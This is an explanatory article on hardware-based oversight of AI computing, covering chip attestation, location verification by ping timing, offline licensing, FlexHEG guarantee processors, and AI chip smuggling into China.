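# AI chip market turnover and the durability of hardware-based AI oversight

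## AI accelerators and the controls proposed for them

Hardware-based oversight of AI means monitoring or limiting AI computing through features of the chips that do it or of the equipment around them. Most proposals concern AI accelerators, the specialised processors used in AI data centres. The proposed controls range from checking which country a chip is in to requiring a licence without which the chip stops working. Any such control is useful only if it is on the chips in use when a rule needs enforcing. This is hard to ensure because chip firms release new accelerators every year or two, some designs never reach a customer, and large buyers switch makers or start designing their own chips.

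### What an accelerator is and how it reaches a data centre

Most of the work in running a neural network, the kind of program behind almost all current AI, is multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. A general-purpose processor runs a few streams of instructions very quickly, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that do the multiplications at the same time. The best-known accelerator, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was originally made to draw images, and AI researchers began using it around 2010. Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) for neural networks from the start. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators working as one machine, so the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips.

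Few firms are involved in taking an AI accelerator from design to data centre. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI computing, describes most of the process. It starts with a designer, often working with a partner. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom has long worked with Google on the TPU, and that Marvell and Alchip help Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, with its Trainium accelerator. The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips. For leading accelerators this is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that feed data to the computing part, or logic. TSMC joins the memory and logic on a thin silicon wiring layer in a packaging process called CoWoS. In Epoch AI's model, the logic wafer is completed about ten weeks before the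 finished accelerator is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. A server maker then mounts the accelerators, typically eight to a machine, alongside ordinary processors, network cards and cooling, and the machines are installed in data centre racks.

Nvidia and AMD make merchant chips, which are on sale to any buyer. Cloud firms and AI developers, such as Google and Amazon, also design custom chips mainly for their own use. A merchant chip may pass through resellers to an owner unknown to its maker. A custom chip normally goes straight into its designer's own data centers, which makes it easier to locate, but the company a regulator would want to check also writes the chip's firmware and holds its keys. Some custom chips are also sold to others. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs, Google's custom chips, to outside customers such as Anthropic. Epoch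 AI also estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs.

Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest data-centre operators, or "hyperscalers". Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, so that it can add up chips of very different speeds.

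### Why chips became a target for oversight

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard form of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developing AI takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or algorithm, and nobody can recall the copies. Computing hardware differs in three ways. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power; the paper cites an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. It is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.

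The paper also notes that a few companies dominate the supply chain. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC had around 90% of leading-edge contract manufacturing in 2020, and Nvidia has more than 90% of data-centre GPU design. A government with influence over these companies can therefore affect nearly every accelerator.

The first three properties hold whoever designs the chips, because they come from chips being physical objects. Concentration could fade, as Sastry and colleagues warned. It also covers both design and manufacturing, which can change independently. When Google or Amazon designs its own accelerator, Nvidia's share of design falls but TSMC's share of manufacturing does not. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together take roughly 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI. A rule applied at the foundry would still cover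 the newcomers' chips, but those chips would lack any feature that exists only in Nvidia's firmware.

The argument also supports on-chip controls less than people sometimes assume. A large data centre is visible from its power supply and cooling even if its chips have no special features, and several of the policies in the paper, such as a chip registry or reports from cloud providers, need nothing on the chip. The case for on-chip controls therefore has to rest on what the chip can verify or block.

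### How a chip proves what it is

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions. The maker can replace firmware after a chip is sold but cannot change the circuits, so how soon a control could arrive depends largely on whether it needs new circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for instance, treats a firmware off-switch on existing security hardware as the fastest option, and proposes thousands of small security blocks in future chips as a much more secure one.

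Replaceable firmware is trustworthy only if something beneath it checks it. The root of trust, a small protected part of the chip that holds its keys, verifies the firmware. Attestation relies on the root of trust to produce a signed statement that proves the chip's identity and the state of its software. The Internet's main standards body has a vocabulary for attestation that fits any maker's hardware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three roles: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares the evidence with reference values, and a relying party decides what to do with the result.

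In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how this works on an Nvidia H100, partly by intercepting the traffic between the chip and its software. A simplified account follows.

1. At manufacture the chip receives a unique secret key, burned permanently into its fuses. A certificate that leads back to Nvidia vouches for the matching public key.
2. At start-up, code in read-only memory checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware and derives a second key, the attestation key, from the mixture.
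3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, running from the attestation key up to Nvidia's own root certificate. It substitutes its own trusted copy of the root, checks the signatures, and asks an Nvidia online service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
4. The verifier then requests the attestation report. The report holds 64 records, with a digital fingerprint for each component measured, and carries a signature from the attestation key.
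5. From a second Nvidia service the verifier downloads the correct fingerprints for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares. One mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

A chip that passes the check is a genuine Nvidia GPU running firmware that Nvidia recognises. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the check does not show where the chip is. The firmware measurements alone also do not show how much training the chip has done. The check depends on Nvidia throughout. If the company stopped running either online service for an old model, the procedure in this form could not be completed, even for a sound chip.

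Nvidia built these protections for commercial use, so that customers renting a GPU could keep their data secret from the cloud operator. The design assumes an attacker who controls the host machine, but Gu and colleagues note that it does not cover one who opens the chip package to probe the wiring inside. When the chip is used for oversight, its own user may be trying to defeat the control, with the hardware in hand and plenty of time, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) stress in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Gu and colleagues could test the protected mode only on a single GPU, but on Nvidia's later Blackwell generation it also encrypts the links between several GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

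### The controls and what they are for

Most proposals fall into five families, and the first four need something from the chip or its firmware.

Location verification measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a challenge from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Compute metering counts the operations a chip performs, or a stand-in such as clock cycles, and signs the total so that the owner cannot falsify it. Under offline licensing, the chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid signed licence for a set amount of use. Intel already sells some processor features on a similar principle. Limits on linking chips target large training runs, which need fast connections among many accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions, a fixed group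 of chips that communicate at high speed only with each other and an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect.

The fifth family, data centre monitoring, requires few or no special features in the accelerator. It uses power meters, network measurements, billing records, cameras and inspectors' visits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates inspections and billing records as deployable now, and on-chip metering as still needing research and development. Software that reads such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Off-chip methods are attractive because they might also cover accelerators with no security features. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, rely on them for this but leave open whether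 they can handle every case.

Export enforcement is the most immediate use for these controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, but officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In one reported case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Location verification is meant to detect that move to China. If the chips also needed a renewable licence, they would be far less useful once it lapsed.

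Domestic rules on large training runs depend on how much computation a run uses. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari observes that both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Metering the computation done on chips could provide that check.

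International agreements would demand the most from hardware controls, because the parties may have strong reasons to cheat and little reason to trust each other. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see such agreements as the main use for their proposal, an extra processor on the device that can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are unmonitored. On-chip controls help mainly with the first task, and they cannot reveal an older accelerator that lacks them in an undeclared building.

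The strength a control needs therefore depends on its purpose. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from owners who spend little on attacks and are very afraid of being caught, through owners who spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, to owners who do not care whether they are caught. A cloud company under a domestic reporting rule is probably close to the first group, and a government that has decided to break a treaty could be in the last.

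### What it means for a control to last

Durability is how far a control keeps its coverage and its function as makers, designs and buyers change. It comes down to three questions.

Coverage is the share of all installed accelerator capacity that has a working control. The number of chip models on the market can be a very poor guide to it. Suppose that ten models are in use and the only one with the control supplies 90% of the world's H100-equivalents. Coverage is then 90%, and the other nine models could disappear without changing coverage much. If a single hyperscaler moves half its purchases to a chip without the control, coverage can fall quickly even though only one product has changed. The total capacity is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, which leaves about 4.5 million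 with less certain owners.

A control may stop working when the chip's design or maker changes. One that depends on a particular Nvidia security processor may need rebuilding for a TPU, and perhaps for Nvidia's own next generation. O'Gara and colleagues warn against fitting controls too closely to today's most common chips, because many large technology companies now have their own chip design projects.

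A hardware control may need updating because the rule it enforces can change. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations may become 10<sup>26</sup>, or a country may move on or off a restricted list. CNAS favours limits whose settings the exporter can alter after sale, so that a whole generation of hardware is not locked into one approach. This works only if the maker still issues updates. An accelerator is unsupported if it is still in use after its maker has stopped providing firmware, keys or licences. It may then keep computing for years under an outdated rule or, if it needs fresh licences, stop altogether.

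Opinions differ on what governments should do. Some people want dedicated controls built into new chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), for example, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre accelerator. Others would start with existing chip features, such as secure start-up and attestation, and add what is missing through firmware. Still others oppose any mandate because they are concerned about security, privacy and government overreach. The Clipper chip, a 1990s telephone encryption chip with built-in access for US agencies, raised the same concerns and never came into wide use.

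## The case for building controls into the chip

People who want controls built into accelerators argue that few firms would have to cooperate, because the supply chain is concentrated, and that few chips would be affected. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A rule could cover those chips without affecting phones, cars or laptops. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, argues that a few allied countries house the supply chain, so an agreement among them could put controls on every cutting-edge chip.

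Advocates also see on-chip controls as a way to avoid wider export bans. Export controls are a weak tool by themselves, according to CNAS. To be effective they must be broad, which makes US firms less competitive and gives other countries a reason to drop American companies from their supply chains. O'Gara and colleagues consider a country through which smugglers send chips to China. The US could ban sales to that country, or it could allow sales of chips that report their location and stop working in a restricted place. To create an incentive, CNAS (2024) proposed in a December follow-up that the Commerce Department list a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions.

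A control built into a chip also moves with it. A smuggler who removes the chips from an inspected data centre leaves the cameras and power meters behind, but the chips still contain the licence check.

Hardware controls could let rival states verify an AI agreement without revealing their secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that no major state will limit its own AI work without proof that the others are doing the same, and that ordinary inspections thorough enough to provide that proof would expose military and commercial secrets. A neutral inspector who reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would solve this, but the major powers are unlikely to agree on one. A small open-source device beside each chip could instead examine the work locally and release only a short signed claim, for instance that a model took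 fewer than a stated number of operations to train.

### How an offline licence works

Several of the designs depend on a licence. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed licensing for AI chips in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). O'Gara and colleagues describe the scheme's three parts as a licence, a meter and a throttle. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, describes a simple version that needs only new firmware. It works roughly as follows.

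1. A regulator writes a small file that states a number of clock cycles, the chip it is for and a licence number, and signs the file with a private key.
2. When the chip starts up or uses up its old allowance, it looks in its permanent memory for a new licence.
3. The chip checks the signature, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It records the licence number, adds the cycles to its allowance and runs.
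5. When the allowance is gone and there is no new licence, it halts.

The signature prevents forgery, the rising number prevents an owner from using one licence twice, and the chip's identity prevents chips from sharing a licence. Ansari reports that in the RAND version, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance.

Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the regulator wants to license 30 days of work. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the licence has to cover about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. If the chip's clock ticks two billion times a second, the number in the licence file is about 5.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. The cycle count sets an upper limit on operations, because real training does not keep a chip at its peak speed. A chip running at 40% of peak would use up the licence after about 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

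Reaching the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month would take about 3,860 of these chips at full speed. If their licences lapsed and they fell to 1% performance, the same job would need about 386,000, which would strongly deter anyone from running a large project on stolen hardware. But a single licence does not show whether its chip is working alone or is one of 3,860 training the same model. A regulator could ration the licences each owner gets, but would have to track work across chips to measure the computation behind a particular model.

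Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an operator could also get around cycle counting by secretly leaving a chip idle and saving its allowance for later. They suggest requiring usage reports. Meters could also track energy, multiplications, and data moved to memory or between chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Several meters together would be harder to evade, and a regulator could switch between them if the way people build AI changes.

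### Thousands of small locks

A firmware licence usually depends on checks in only a few places. An attacker with physical access can disturb the chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature, which makes an invalid signature pass on a poorly protected chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* presents Petrie's later design, which counters this attack by repeating the check in thousands of separate circuits.

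Each circuit, or security block, controls a small piece of logic that the chip cannot work without, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a nonce, a single-use random number, and the chip sends the nonces to whoever authorises the chip's use, probably through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and sends it back. The block verifies the signature, raises its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the logic stops, and the resulting errors spoil the wider computation. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

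The default is "off" because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a shielded chip at an unknown location. The nonces make old licences useless. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences per block per day for five years, the blocks would produce about 3.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> nonces. Each nonce is 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 10<sup>-25</sup>.

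The blocks take up very little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which the paper rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, compared with the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. That is 0.5% of the chip, as the paper says, assuming the blocks are as densely packed as the rest. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and leaks through power use and timing. That concern is fair, but it is mostly about whether such a small block can be secure. Even if each block were five times as large, the total would be only 2.5% of the transistors.

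The chip stores only the authoriser's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the circuit, so there is no secret on it to steal. The authoriser keeps the private key. Petrie does not say who the authoriser should be, but mentions domestic regulators and groups of countries in an agreement. Anyone who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie therefore recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches, and a rule that several parties must act together to sign. Nobody can replace the public key after manufacture, so arrangements for the private key have to last as long as the hardware does.

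Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a billion dollars trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A government that openly attacks its own chips is a harder case. Either might use a focused ion beam, which cuts and rebuilds microscopic wiring. The most common versions of this tool are too coarse for the features on current accelerators, and the attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits on every chip.

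Petrie also wants several kinds of block on the same chip, in case someone breaks one. One variant uses no cryptography. The chip shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That would take some 33 million attempts, or about a year at one per second.

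This design is still only a proposal. Only the accelerator's designer could add the blocks, and a faulty block could stop legitimate work. Operators who keep their data centres off the internet may also worry about sending nonces out of the building. The paper estimates the data at about 10 kilobytes, though 10,000 blocks with separate 128-bit nonces would produce 160 kilobytes. Either amount is small, but the operator has to trust that the data contains only nonces.

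### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, put the control in a separate processor. This guarantee processor shares a sealed enclosure with the accelerator and its memory, and has access to the data and instructions going in and out. In the version Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data and instructions have to pass through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor controls. The processor can then record what the chip does, sign claims about it, or block work that breaks a rule.

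Unlike a plain licence, it can follow a computation across many chips. Each device starts with a new identity and a counter at zero. When it sends data to another device, it attaches a log listing every device whose work could have affected that data and the number of operations each has performed. The receiving device merges this log with its own, keeping the higher count for each device.

The log keeps a separate entry for each accelerator to prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, the second would send back a total of 3,000, and the first would add this to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they already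 exchange.

A developer could still cheat by stopping a run just below the limit and feeding the half-trained model back in as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that large inputs should require either an auditor to confirm where they came from or a long delay. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. This would slow cheating but not prevent it, and the auditing could be a lot of work.

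Each device has a private key, protected by the enclosure, for signing its claims. Separate keys, kept outside the device, authorise changes to its rules. The holder of these keys could be the owner alone, a regulator, or a group of governments of which some minimum number must sign.

If inspectors will visit, the enclosure only needs to show visible damage when opened. But if the device has to enforce a rule against an owner who does not care about getting caught, it must detect the intrusion and disable the accelerator before the owner can get around the rule. Proposals include wire meshes that detect cuts, stored voltage that burns out the circuits, and a thin layer of nanothermite, which produces intense heat when ignited. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power is off.

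Similar protection exists for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these products, although someone has broken an older IBM device, and Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today. An AI chip is also much harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which means air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues add that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt training on thousands of chips, and the damage would be worse if an alarm destroyed the accelerator.

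It is uncertain how much built-in controls would slow a chip. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. Special circuits could reduce this. Ansari considers it an open question how much passing all data through a guarantee processor would slow the chip overall.

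Developers could build FlexHEG without waiting for a new accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think the best component for outsiders to adapt is the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which Amazon uses as a security boundary in its data centres. They estimate that research costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version. A card is less secure than a circuit inside the chip because it is easier to separate from the chip. O'Gara and colleagues also favour additions to existing hardware, because the stock of chips without controls grows while designers work on new chips. Advocates of hardware controls therefore disagree about how closely to integrate the controls with the chip.

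### Counters that are already on the chip

The cheapest design starts with circuits that Nvidia already ships. According to Ansari, the RAND proposal notes that the H100 has performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. With some added logic, a licence could cap one or more of these measures, and the chip would slow down when it reached a cap.

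This design gives the maker more power than the other designs do. A regulator could hold the key that signs licences, but accelerators accept only firmware that their maker has signed. Nvidia would therefore have to write or at least approve the meter's code, and could later change it. A government that trusts Nvidia may accept this, but a rival government probably would not, especially if it could not inspect the code.

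The counters are also the easiest of the three to attack, because they are accessible through firmware and were not designed to resist an owner who wants a false reading. Ansari recommends the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors in enclosures for international verification. This seems sensible, because a government might try much harder to cheat than a cloud company.

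### Why advocates expect updatable rules to last

A limit fixed in the circuits would soon be out of date. Ansari notes that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold has stayed the same. At that rate, training runs grow about a thousandfold in five years. By the time a chip with a permanent cap was retired, the cap would no longer separate large runs from ordinary ones.

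*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that called for funding and research teams, set two essential requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without destroying the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. To meet the second requirement, the guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer. The same device could check its location under an export rule, count operations under a domestic law, and later enforce a treaty not yet drafted.

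An update takes effect only if enough of the authorised parties sign it. Changing a number within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than replacing all the rules. An update can also change who signs, so control could pass from one government to a group of them. Each operating licence can specify a minimum firmware version, to prevent owners from ignoring a new rule. If licences last three months, an owner can put off a new rule for three months at most.

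Letting signers update a chip's rules is a good way to handle changes in policy, but it could also let them impose far harsher rules than owners expected. David Dalrymple, who came up with FlexHEG, wanted some rules to permanently limit later ones, so that no update could force a chip to report on its user. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably could not do this. Someone would have to define "reporting" or "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to check, then write enforcement code that never needed correction. Guaranteeing a minimum level of service poses a similar problem, because a security flaw in the permanent part might be impossible to fix without the owner's cooperation.

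They also gave up the idea that the device could check compliance with every rule by itself. A chip cannot distinguish a search for software weaknesses meant to repair them from one meant to exploit them. Early versions would probably need occasional inspections and a register of owners, which the original plan was meant to make unnecessary. Updates reach only existing devices, so a country that can make its own chips could leave an agreement gradually by producing ones without a guarantee processor.

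Frequent replacement of accelerators may help security. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if chips last about three years and each generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to keep starting over. A variety of designs would also limit how many chips any one attack could unlock. Both benefits depend on every new design including the control.

### What exists so far

The main objection to on-chip controls is that nobody has built a version strong enough for governments to rely on. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues, who rate on-chip mechanisms at low readiness because there are no working prototypes. Ansari also notes that Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". The flexHEG memo of August 2024 expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

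Progress has been slower than that. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and a team demonstrated an early prototype that month. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail, but this is far from a sealed device that can stop a forbidden training run. By early 2026, no FlexHEG project appeared to be active, although a few startups were working on tamper protection for AI servers.

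Commercial security has progressed further. Developers have used existing secure hardware to test a model while hiding the model from the tester and the test from the model's owner. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on signed records of how a model was trained. These technologies and the encryption between GPUs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips are useful parts for a guarantee processor, but none of them stops an owner who controls the machine from running different software.

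The idea may be workable even though no prototype exists. Compact signature checkers, secure start-up and hardened enclosures all exist separately, and Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. The controls may also not need to be tamper-proof. Ansari argues that it is enough for cheating to cost companies and criminal groups more than complying, and for cheating by governments to leave evidence that inspectors can find. Still, nobody has shown that the parts work together on a hot, fast chip in a cluster of thousands.

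Even if a prototype succeeded, someone could alter the design before production and put the same backdoor in every chip. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from governments than attacks on individual chips. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of defence.

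Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some appear more than once because their easy and hard versions can differ greatly in readiness. The table lists most of the mechanisms.

| Rating by Ansari | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; access limits by cloud providers; export controls; compute licensing based on reports |
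| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; chip registries; location checks in software; attestation with commercial security features; limits on cluster size through outside equipment |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering; FlexHEG claims; proof of how a model was trained; attestation that can withstand governments; hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
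| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; networking limits built into chips |

These are one author's judgements, based on published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Ansari also groups together mechanisms that need very different amounts of further work. On-chip metering "requires R&D" whether it means adapting the H100's counters or adding thousands of new circuits. But the 2024 FlexHEG memo was not much more optimistic about FlexHEG's own components. It rated their readiness from 2 to 6 and aimed for at least 7, the level at which Ansari calls something deployable.

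All three designs in this section fall under "requires R&D", and Ansari finds that treaties would depend most on mechanisms in that group. Software location checks and commercial attestation, the on-chip options with better ratings, use security features that some accelerators already have.

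## The case for tracking chips with features they already have

Many supporters of hardware-based oversight would use features that accelerators already have rather than wait for a new kind of chip. They would rely mainly on a unique key, replaceable firmware and a network connection, and send inspectors where those are not enough. Because this needs no new circuits, a government could apply it to whichever accelerators are selling and change methods later without asking any company to redesign its products.

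The main supporters of this view are the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. They want less than FlexHEG's designers do, mostly to know which country an exported chip is in so that officials can catch smugglers. They also accept imperfect tools. The IAPS report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) considers only methods that could be in place in about a year, and argues that a method is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even though some people will still manage it.

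### How chips go missing

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise. That is about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, and enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but these give only a minimum, so researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise points out that nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden, which would make the true total either two or ten times the known one.

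The known routes vary a lot. More than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips get to China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia, and one importer under US scrutiny had handled $4.6 billion worth of chips.

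An exported chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and Feldgoise notes that each sale is a chance to divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers abroad. These methods have led to indictments, but BIS has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

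Nvidia used to play down smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket" after a report that its restricted B300 chips were inside the network of the state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he does believe smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

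### Timing a reply

The main technical proposal is ping-based location verification, the timing check described earlier. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) compared it with other ways to locate a chip and found it the most promising. Satellite positioning is much more precise, but its signals barely reach the inside of a data centre and are easier to fake. The procedure works roughly as follows.

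1. A trusted server at a known position, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The landmark multiplies the time by the speed of the signal and halves the result, because the signal went both ways. The chip cannot be farther away than that.
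5. Other landmarks do the same. The chip must be inside all of the circles.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a reply over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. The 1,500 km given earlier for the same reply uses the speed of light in empty space. A smuggler with private radio links could send signals faster than fibre does, so only the 1,500 km limit always holds.

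Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is just across the border in Malaysia. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre and at least 17 by any means, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of that city. A circle of that radius has 4% of the area of the 1,000 km circle implied by the Singapore reply.

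Real replies are slower than these because cables take detours, network equipment adds a short delay, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, a chip in the same building as the landmark could seem to be 400 km away. The owner can also add a delay on purpose. But every delay makes the chip look farther away, and no change the owner makes to the connection can make it look nearer than the speed of light allows.

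A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip may be in China or it may be in Malaysia behind a congested link. So supporters describe a failed check as a lead for investigators, not as proof of smuggling. If honest operators often failed the check, BIS would spend its time investigating them, so the scheme needs enough landmarks near data centres.

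CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Tech Times report. A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back, which leaves hardly any room for signing and network delays. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it is less useful near a border and cannot reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

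The method is cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At the prices in the Russian case, that would buy fewer than 30 chips. According to AI Frontiers, the accelerators already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update that lets them respond to landmarks. James Petrie, who designed the off-switch described earlier and once worked on firmware at Intel, told the publication that this would probably take Nvidia little work. Owners would still have to install the update, and they might not do so quickly.

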